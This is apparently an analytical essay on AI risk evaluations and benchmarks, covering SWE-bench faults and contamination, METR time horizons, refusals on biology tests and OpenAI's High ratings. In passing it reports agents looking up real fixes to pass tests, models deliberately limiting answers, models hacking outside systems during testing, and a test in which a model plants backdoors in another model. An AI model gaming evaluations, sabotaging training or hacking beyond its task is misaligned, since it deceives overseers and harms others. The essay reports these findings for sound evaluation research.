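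The filter probably removed many workable tasks. If the 500 tasks are typical of those that passed the check, GPT-4o must have solved about 8 per cent of the rejected tasks to reach 16 per cent overall. OpenAI called the filtering "likely to be overzealous".

OpenAI had corrected the tasks with great care, but it did much less to draw out the model's ability, running each scaffold only once with default or documented settings. It also used the public leaderboard as evidence of what others might achieve. GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7 per cent with an early scaffold to 28.3 per cent with one called CodeR, and OpenAI concluded that risk testers have to consider improvements that outsiders might make.

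### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

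At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required a detail the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, or checked for features nobody had requested. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent (*SWE-bench Verified*). The 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16 per cent of the full benchmark. If a model can pass none of them by writing a good fix, the highest score it can honestly earn is about 84 per cent, barely above the best score at the time.

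The other problem was contamination, where a model's training data contain the test's questions or answers. The SWE-bench fixes are public code, which developers use to train models. To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to elicit them from another model, then checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the human-written fixes or details of the task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID number.

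GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. In one, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced the required setting. Those 31 tasks account for about 6 points of the benchmark score, as much as the top score had risen in six months. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two OpenAI staff members, Olivia Watkins thought it quite possible that models had already reached the highest score they could get without contamination.

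### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed it at Scale AI to limit contamination. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are in a private set kept for later checks, and 276 come from code the company bought from start-ups. The public tasks use projects whose licences make commercial developers wary of training on them. The tasks are also larger, with solutions averaging 107 lines across four files.

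With one scaffold and one attempt of at most 50 turns, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6 per cent of the public tasks. Scores were far lower on the start-ups' private code, where GPT-5 solved 15.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 41.8 per cent of the public ones. Contamination could explain some of that gap, though the private code may be harder.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tracks SWE-Bench Pro partly to inform discussions of safety. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it tested every model with the same scaffold, Terminus 2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 per cent against 50.5 for GPT-5.4. In the companies' own results, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7 to 53.4. CAIS also found agents looking up the real fix in the project's history or on the web, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub.

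OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, while engineers who checked the suspect tasks found 249. By then the best score had reached 80.3 per cent, or 587 tasks. Even on the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests miss incomplete fixes. Others require a model to guess or remember an unstated detail.

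### What a faulty task does to a decision

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 30 of them reject every honest solution. Of the 70 sound tasks, a model called Maple solves 42 and another called Larch solves 35. Maple leads the leaderboard by 42 per cent to 35, and it still leads, by 60 per cent to 50, when the broken tasks are removed.

Suppose Maple's developer has promised extra safeguards at 50 per cent. Maple appears to be safely below that threshold on the full set, but it is well above it on the sound tasks. The fault didn't affect the ranking, but it reversed the decision about safeguards. A tester following METR's guidelines would probably have noticed the fault, because a correct fix that fails over the name of a function is a spurious failure.

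Contamination can spoil the ranking too. If Larch's training data included the answers to ten of the broken tasks, it would score 45 and overtake Maple. A risk tester would usually worry less about this error, because a score that is too high leads to more caution. But unnecessary safeguards are wasteful, and a developer that suspects contamination has an excuse to dismiss a score that should alarm it. A low score on a contaminated test is still some evidence of safety, since a model that fails even after seeing the answers is probably weak. That argument requires the test to be otherwise sound, and by 2026 the scores on both benchmarks were far too high for it to apply.

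The errors can also offset each other. Larch's score of 45 per cent is closer to its true rate of 50 per cent than its original 35 per cent was, but only because its memory makes up for some of the faulty tests. OpenAI wrote that such flaws could misrepresent safety cases as well as progress.

### Borrowed tasks

Risk testers have often taken tasks from public benchmarks, because good tasks take a lot of work to write. In 2024, METR measured how much elicitation improved GPT-4's performance on 195 tasks, of which 49 came from GAIA and 50 from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Together these made up 40 per cent of the final score. METR picked GAIA questions that were easy to mark and the easier GPQA questions, and let the agent browse the web for the GPQA ones.

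OpenAI's gpt-oss study borrowed more existing material and changed more of it. Wallace and colleagues collected hacking exercises from public contests, including CSAW and Google CTF, and sorted them into high-school, university and professional levels. They drew the training exercises from the high-school and university levels and an unsorted group, and used Cybench to help decide when to stop training. They also blocked websites that carried solutions.

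For biology, Wallace and colleagues took ProtocolQA from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of research skills, and had the model write short answers for another model to grade. They also trained the model on questions from LAB-Bench, GPQA and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They did so because an attacker could, though the makers of a leaderboard would object to a competitor that trained on questions so close to the test.

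### METR's time horizon

The time horizon has moved in the opposite direction, from risk evaluation to general benchmark. METR developed it, and others now use it as a general measure of progress. Epoch AI includes it among its own benchmarks in *METR Time Horizons*. METR also measures many public models, sometimes for risk assessments and sometimes to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

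The 50 per cent time horizon depends on how long people need for a task, not on how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the team tunes a scaffold on separate tasks and then runs the agent six times on each test task. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a skilled person takes. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, the curve has the form

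p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^b

where H is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right-hand side is 1 and the chance is 50 per cent.

If an agent solves 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks, its odds of success fall sixteenfold, from 4:1 to 1:4, as the tasks become sixteen times as long. The odds therefore halve each time the length doubles, so b is 1. The 50 per cent horizon, where the odds are even, is two hours, and the 80 per cent horizon is half an hour.

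Real agents' successes are less evenly spread than this. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How far to trust the hours

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different testing software. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. Since 2023 the longest time horizon had doubled about every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones. METR had timed people on only five of the new set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others.

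The best models soon went beyond what these tasks could measure. In March, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally. Since May, METR has warned on its page that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came in June, varied widely.

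METR's time horizons also depend on how long people took to complete the tasks, and METR treats those times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with uncertain times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But if the recorded times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

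These errors matter much less to someone following progress than to someone with a threshold, because the trend would look the same with or without them. If a developer has promised to act at 20 hours and the model is measured at 12, an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction means the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption about the shape of the relationship between task length and difficulty and refitted the results of 26 models. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Many forecasts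 treat these increases as equal, but expecting the same pace for both requires some other justification.

People also disagree about how well the hours METR reports reflect performance on ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be marked by computer, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's measure with data on the tasks AI completes inside two companies. At 80 per cent success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These were other people's projections, not METR's measurements, and the companies measured different work.

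METR broadened its tests in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

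### One set of tasks, several kinds of test

The table applies the three marks of a risk test to these cases.

| Use of the tasks | Effort to raise the score | Worst case considered | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent on SWE-bench | New scaffold, one attempt | None | None |
| OpenAI's first results on SWE-bench Verified | Existing scaffolds, one run, default settings | Stronger scaffolds that others might build | Evidence towards a Medium rating |
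| METR's GPT-4 experiment | Four scaffolds of its own | None | None |
| OpenAI's hacking tests of gpt-oss | Retraining, several methods, repeated attempts | Skilled attacker with a seven-figure budget | Whether the model reached High |
| Time horizon on METR's public page | Scaffold tuned on separate tasks | None | None |
| Time horizon in METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report | The same, plus a review of failed runs | Automated AI research; a model copying itself beyond human control | Whether further development was low-risk |

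The last two rows show most clearly that a set of tasks is not a risk test by itself. METR published a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its public page, where readers could compare the model with others. In its report on the same model, METR used the horizon to assess two specific dangers and considered whether a large error would change its conclusion.

It also doesn't matter much who runs the test. METR evaluates AI risk, but its GPT-4 experiment did not test dangerous abilities. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified for its risk framework, yet the benchmark's first results met only some of the requirements for a risk test. The announcement linked the benchmark to a Medium risk rating without giving a score that would lead to one.

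The tasks limit what testers can learn, however carefully they elicit a model's ability. A test of fixing GitHub issues doesn't measure what a model can do with pathogens, and OpenAI acknowledged that even for autonomy, SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of the Medium level. Watkins told Latent Space that coding was one important part of automating research, and that OpenAI now had to test whether models could automate the research itself. She expected that OpenAI would probably not release realistic tasks of that kind, because they would need code that AI companies keep secret. If so, outside teams could not compete on those tasks or check them for faults.

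## Would the benchmarks have supplied the same evidence without a risk framing?

Risk testers have borrowed many of their tasks from public benchmarks, and leaderboard competitors have sometimes raised scores further than risk testers did. People might therefore have learned about dangerous abilities just as soon without a catastrophic-risk framing.

Answering this requires a specific model, a specific danger threshold and a date. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The question is whether, without any risk test, someone with the power to delay that release would have known by about that date that the model might have crossed the threshold. Knowing that it was better than the last model, or that some later model would eventually cross, would not be enough. OpenAI had released the previous model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex,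 seven weeks earlier. At that pace, someone who reached the same conclusion six months late would be three or four models behind.

### Two imagined histories

One counterfactual removes the risk framing, along with ARC's test of GPT-4 for self-copying, METR, SecureBio and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA would still exist, because their makers wanted useful agents, and companies would still compete to sell those agents. It is less certain that Cybench and SWE-bench Verified would exist, because Cybench's makers cited misuse and OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified to track a risk.

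In a history without the risk framing, companies and academics treat AI as an ordinary product until security agencies take an interest. These agencies already plan for worst cases, and OpenAI has drawn on people who work in national security. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company wrote its questions on biological threats with Gryphon Scientific because the firm had handled dangerous agents in national security work. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) mentions work with Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, on AI in wet labs. A security agency could probably have assembled similar tests.

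An agency would probably have started testing late, though, and kept the results secret. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, recounts disclosures from summer 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside systems during testing. An agency that waited for disclosures like these would have started a year after OpenAI's first High rating in biology and about six months after its first in cybersecurity. It might have waited even longer, because the hacks happened during tests, and there would have been fewer tests in a world without risk testing.

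Taylor, who established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wants public, standardised safety benchmarks. A secret agency test could inform a minister, but outsiders could not use it to check an AI system's safety.

### Software and AI research

Commercial benchmarks are most likely to suffice for software. Companies pay for coding agents, so developers measure coding ability constantly and advertise the results. The risk threshold is also close to a commercial goal. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in AI self-improvement when it matches a good mid-career research engineer, and many firms would pay for such a model.

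OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) describes four tests of this ability. Two were MLE-bench and PaperBench, benchmarks that OpenAI researchers had published. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce recent AI papers from scratch. The other two used OpenAI's own work. In one, the model had to replicate code changes that the company's engineers had made. In the other, it had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day.

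Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) listed only tests on internal work. The new model did about as well as its predecessor on the code changes and slightly worse on the 20 problems, and OpenAI ruled out High capability.

A company unconcerned with catastrophic risk would probably still run the internal tests to find out which engineering tasks it could hand to a model, but it would have much less reason to publish the results. Without the risk framing, executives would therefore have learned about as much as they did, while legislators would have learned less.

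Sabotage is an exception, because no customer wants an agent that is good at it and a commercial benchmark would probably not have measured it. According to OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo Research told GPT-5.3-Codex to damage another model by fine-tuning it, for instance by planting a backdoor. Its mean score, counting the best of ten attempts, was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and it substantially outperformed human practitioners. The ordinary research tests had shown no gain between those two models. Apollo's tasks were short and took place in a sandbox, and did not show whether the model could hide sabotage from people watching for it.

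### Hacking and DARPA's contest

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them without human help. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, these systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

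DARPA wanted better defences, so the contest might well have gone ahead in both imagined histories. Its results would have shown a security official, six months before the first High rating in cybersecurity, that AI systems could find flaws in large, real programs. There was similar evidence in 2024, when Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite.

But the contest could not have shown which model had crossed a risk threshold. Each result was for a team's whole system, which combined language models with conventional tools. The teams earned points for finding a flaw, proving it with an input that triggered it, and fixing it. They did not have to take over a machine or move through a defended network, as an attacker would have to.

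Hacking puzzles would have provided another warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI took the puzzles from public contests, so an outside team could have recorded a similar rise. By the end of 2025, an official would have had good reason to expect serious hacking ability soon, with or without a risk framing.

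### What a biology benchmark shows when the model refuses

Commercial demand produces some biology tests. Drug companies want help in the laboratory, and OpenAI worked with industry experts to build GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in biology. They tested it on medicinal chemistry, quantitative biology and help with laboratory procedures. OpenAI tested the model separately for risk and rated it High. But GPT-Rosalind-5.5 came well after July 2025, when OpenAI first gave a model a High rating in biology.

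Wallace and colleagues found substantial refusals from the released gpt-oss on only one of their biology tests, the written questions about creating a threat. The others were harmless proxies, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, so in August 2025 an outsider with only the public model could have measured the model's troubleshooting ability fairly well.

Some later models refused harmless proxies too. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in two of its tests, on human pathogens and molecular biology, so it uses their "refusal-corrected" scores when comparing them with other models. OpenAI reports that on its multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or deliberately limited its answer 30 per cent of the time, so its score understated its ability.

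Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of the questions on such a test and answers 70 per cent of the rest correctly. A leaderboard that counts refusals as failures would give it 49 per cent. Excluding refusals gives 70 per cent. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, which gives 79 per cent. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent on the tacit-knowledge test, so the way refusals are counted can determine whether the model scores well below or well above that expert.

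OpenAI's rule errs on the side of caution, because the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. An outsider can calculate the 70 but can't know whether the refused questions were harder than the rest.

The risk framing may have caused many of these refusals. Developers would probably have trained models to refuse plain requests for help making weapons in any case, but they would have had less reason to make them refuse difficult questions about viruses. Without that framing, public biology scores might have been more accurate.

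Without the risk framing, there would also have been fewer good test questions. SecureBio and OpenAI wrote several of the most relevant tests because they were worried about misuse, and kept them private so that models could not learn the answers. World-Class Biology, for example, tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 per cent on it, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, so the test could still distinguish between the strongest models in 2026.

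### How closely hazardous knowledge follows general ability

General benchmarks could replace tests of dangerous knowledge if scores on the two always rose and fell together. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how closely they do.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most, to give each model a single general score. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. They then compared the models' ranking on the general score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

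The study measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It counted more hazardous knowledge as less safe, so a negative correlation with capability means that more capable models tended to know more. The correlations with a capability score combining 12 tests were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.675 with one another, but the combined score should correlate better because it is less noisy than any single test.

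This is good evidence that more capable models generally know more about dangerous subjects, but weaker evidence about the models that concern a decision-maker. The 26 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger, and almost any knowledge test would rank such a varied group roughly correctly. The newest models from the leading companies are much closer in capability, so their order on a general benchmark may be a worse guide to their dangerous knowledge.

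General ability was also a poor guide to how well a model resists misuse. On three sets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Ren and colleagues found correlations from −0.28 to −0.43 between general ability and resistance, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick.

### Why a correct ranking does not locate a threshold

Even a perfect correlation between general and hazard scores would not show which models are dangerous. Suppose five models have the general scores below, and the dangerous level on a hazard test is 60. The last two columns give two possible sets of hazard scores.

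| | General benchmark | Hazard test, first possibility | Hazard test, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 12 | 35 |
| Model 2 | 52 | 20 | 48 |
| Model 3 | 61 | 31 | 63 |
| Model 4 | 70 | 44 | 72 |
| Model 5 | 78 | 57 | 81 |

The general benchmark ranks the models correctly in both cases, with a correlation of exactly 1, but no model is dangerous in one case and three are dangerous in the other. Finding out which case is real requires running the hazard test, with about as much elicitation as an attacker would manage. After that, the general scores can help predict the next model's hazard score, so they are a useful supplement to the test but can't replace it.

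Correlations from a small number of models can also be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four benchmarks of agent safety on up to 22 models and showed how easily a pattern can vanish. The benchmarks test behaviour, such as whether an agent carries out harmful tasks or obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data, so the results aren't evidence about dangerous abilities.

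Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between recognising harmless behaviour and a general knowledge test fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

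By a standard approximation, a correlation of −0.64 from seven models is compatible with a true value between about −0.95 and +0.27. The same calculation for the −0.875 that Ren and colleagues found in biology, with 26 models, gives a range of about −0.95 to −0.73. Both ranges should be wider because models from the same company resemble one another. Adding similar models is still unlikely to erase the result for hazardous knowledge.

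Weakness can also pass for good behaviour on a safety benchmark. On AgentHarm, a model scores as safer when it completes less of a harmful task, whether it refuses or just fails. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the safest score of the 18 models. On R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe, Wang and colleagues found that always answering "unsafe" would beat five of 21 real models on the main score.

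### July 2025: the first High in biology

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High in biology. The Decoder's list of public results at launch includes 41.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, 27.4 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and a new best score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. A reader would have learned from these results that the product was very good at research, but little about its ability in biology.

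The risk tests added less evidence than one might expect. OpenAI gave testers a helpful-only version that could browse the web. It scored higher than any other OpenAI model on laboratory procedures but still below the median expert, and it did no better than earlier models on virology questions with images. SecureBio found it about as good as o3 except on tasks that required combining many sources. On ten such questions from World-Class Biology, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. However, SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any new model in the comparison.

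Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it would most help graduate students with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI explained that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that several small gains could together bring a model to that level. A month earlier, it had announced that it expected coming models to reach High.

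The latest gain came mostly from better searching, which BrowseComp also measures, so an outsider could have learned about it from public scores. But OpenAI could tell that the earlier models were close to the threshold only by running biology tests on them, which included private questions and used some versions without refusals. Without those results, a jump on BrowseComp means little for biology, so the decision could not have rested on public benchmarks alone.

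### February 2026: the first High in cybersecurity

OpenAI defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each of these three skills, and a model had to pass all three before OpenAI would consider it possibly High.

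The professional capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, used public material. The third test, Cyber Range, is a private set of simulated networks. The table's SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench figures come from Machine Herald (2026), an online outlet that collected the launch scores. The other figures come from OpenAI's two system cards. Irregular is a security company that tested the models for OpenAI.

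| Test | Source of the tasks | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Public benchmark | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Public benchmark | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Public contests, selected by OpenAI | No material difference | No material difference |
| CVE-Bench | Public benchmark | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Private, OpenAI | 53% | 80% |
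| Network attack simulations | Irregular | 68% | 86% |
| Vulnerability research | Irregular | 75% | 72% |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | None solved | None solved |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below High in December because it wasn't consistent enough on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's tasks three times each, or 102 runs, so the rise from 87 to 90 per cent is a difference of about three runs and could easily be chance. If OpenAI kept the same threshold, it must have been between the two scores. A public benchmark therefore seems to have settled one of the three conditions by a very small margin.

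Cyber Range showed a much clearer change. GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, worked out how it functioned and broke into the server. OpenAI found that earlier models could do this only when given the exact memory addresses they needed.

The Cyber Range scores also depend on the version of the test. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine of the 11 scenarios (82 per cent) in the December version. OpenAI then added four harder scenarios. The model failed all of them, and its score fell to 60 per cent. A score of about 80 per cent was therefore much harder to achieve in February than in December.

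An official with only the public benchmarks would have seen almost no change in hacking ability between the two models. The 13-point rise on Terminal-Bench was a clue, because attackers also work at a command line, but that benchmark does not test hacking specifically. The official would have had nearly as much reason to take precautions with GPT-5.2-Codex as with GPT-5.3-Codex. The public benchmarks could therefore have supported a High rating seven weeks earlier, or no High rating at all, but not one that began with GPT-5.3-Codex.

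The risk tests also gave mixed results. In Irregular's scaffold, the older GPT-5.2 Thinking solved all the network attack simulations and 80 per cent of the vulnerability research tasks, more than GPT-5.3-Codex did in Codex. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as a "conservative deployment posture" and notes that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, which require planning and adapting over many stages. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" in cybersecurity, which is more definite than the company's report.

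### Which marks would commerce have produced?

Developers and customers would have done much of the elicitation for commercial reasons. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI's post-training raised the score far more than METR's best scaffold did. Irregular's method was close to what a demanding customer would do. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and told the agent to carry on when it gave up or asked for hints. Customers have much less reason to remove a model's refusals or to pay for hundreds of attempts at one puzzle.

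Whether tests would have assumed a worst case without a risk framing depends on the field. Security companies are paid to imitate attackers, so the AI industry would have had hacking tests built around an attacker even if it had never discussed catastrophe. Nobody sells a comparable service for biological weapons, although defence contractors and national laboratories have the knowledge. Tests of whether a model would sabotage its developer's own research have no obvious buyer except the developer.

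Decision thresholds are the feature least likely to arise from commercial incentives. A company gains little by announcing in advance which result would delay its product, and its customers usually just want the best model. Insurers or security agencies might demand such a commitment, but probably only after an accident or a frightening result. Without a threshold, a decision-maker could have had every score in the table above but no agreed point at which to act.

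### The case that the framing added little

OpenAI gave its first two High ratings as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praises this aspect of the biology decision. But if being unable to rule out the danger is enough for a High rating, public evidence might have been enough too. General scores were rising quickly, hazardous knowledge increases with general ability, and agents were getting better at long tasks. A cautious official could have inferred the danger from those facts without any private tests.

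But the same facts would have applied to earlier models. OpenAI released o3 without treating it as High in biology, and GPT-5.2-Codex without treating it as High in cybersecurity, because it judged from its tests that they fell short. An official who relied on general progress alone would have had no good reason to single out one release, and would have had to demand safeguards for nearly every new model or for none. Much of the value of a risk test is that it gives a developer some justification for saying a model has not yet reached a threshold. That value depends on whether the judgment is right, which outsiders can't check while the thresholds are unpublished.

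### The case that the framing was essential

The opposing argument is that some of this evidence would have been missing without a risk framing. In biology, testers needed private questions, a model without refusals and experts who knew what an attacker would struggle with. In hacking, only the tests in simulated networks clearly separated GPT-5.3-Codex from its predecessor. Without a threshold, no decision would have depended on any of these results.

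This overstates the loss in hacking, since DARPA's contest, the public puzzles and security companies would all have supported the same conclusion within months. Security agencies could also have supplied the missing biology tests eventually. The delay is hardest to estimate in biology because a model's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen may go unnoticed until somebody tests for it or uses it, whereas anyone can watch an agent break into a computer.

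For AI research, the argument that a risk framing adds evidence is strong only for sabotage. A developer would notice that a model could replace its engineers even if the developer didn't see this as a danger.

### What one history can settle

Existing benchmarks are imperfect evidence of what would have existed without the risk framing, because concern about risk shaped some of them. OpenAI uses MLE-bench to track progress towards models that can improve themselves. Ren and colleagues point out that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was meant to help researchers learn to supervise models that know more than people do. Citing these benchmarks as proof that ordinary research would have sufficed therefore counts some of the risk community's work as ordinary research. But without METR or SecureBio, some of their staff might have built better public benchmarks at universities or companies.

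The comparison also rests on two decisions by one company, which used unpublished thresholds and drew on expert judgement as well as scores. Another developer might have rated the same models differently.

Researchers could partly test this by giving forecasters only the public scores available on each release date, asking them which models were High, and comparing their answers with the developers' ratings. This would measure how well the public scores predict the ratings. It would not show whether the ratings were correct, because nobody has established when a model first crossed either threshold.
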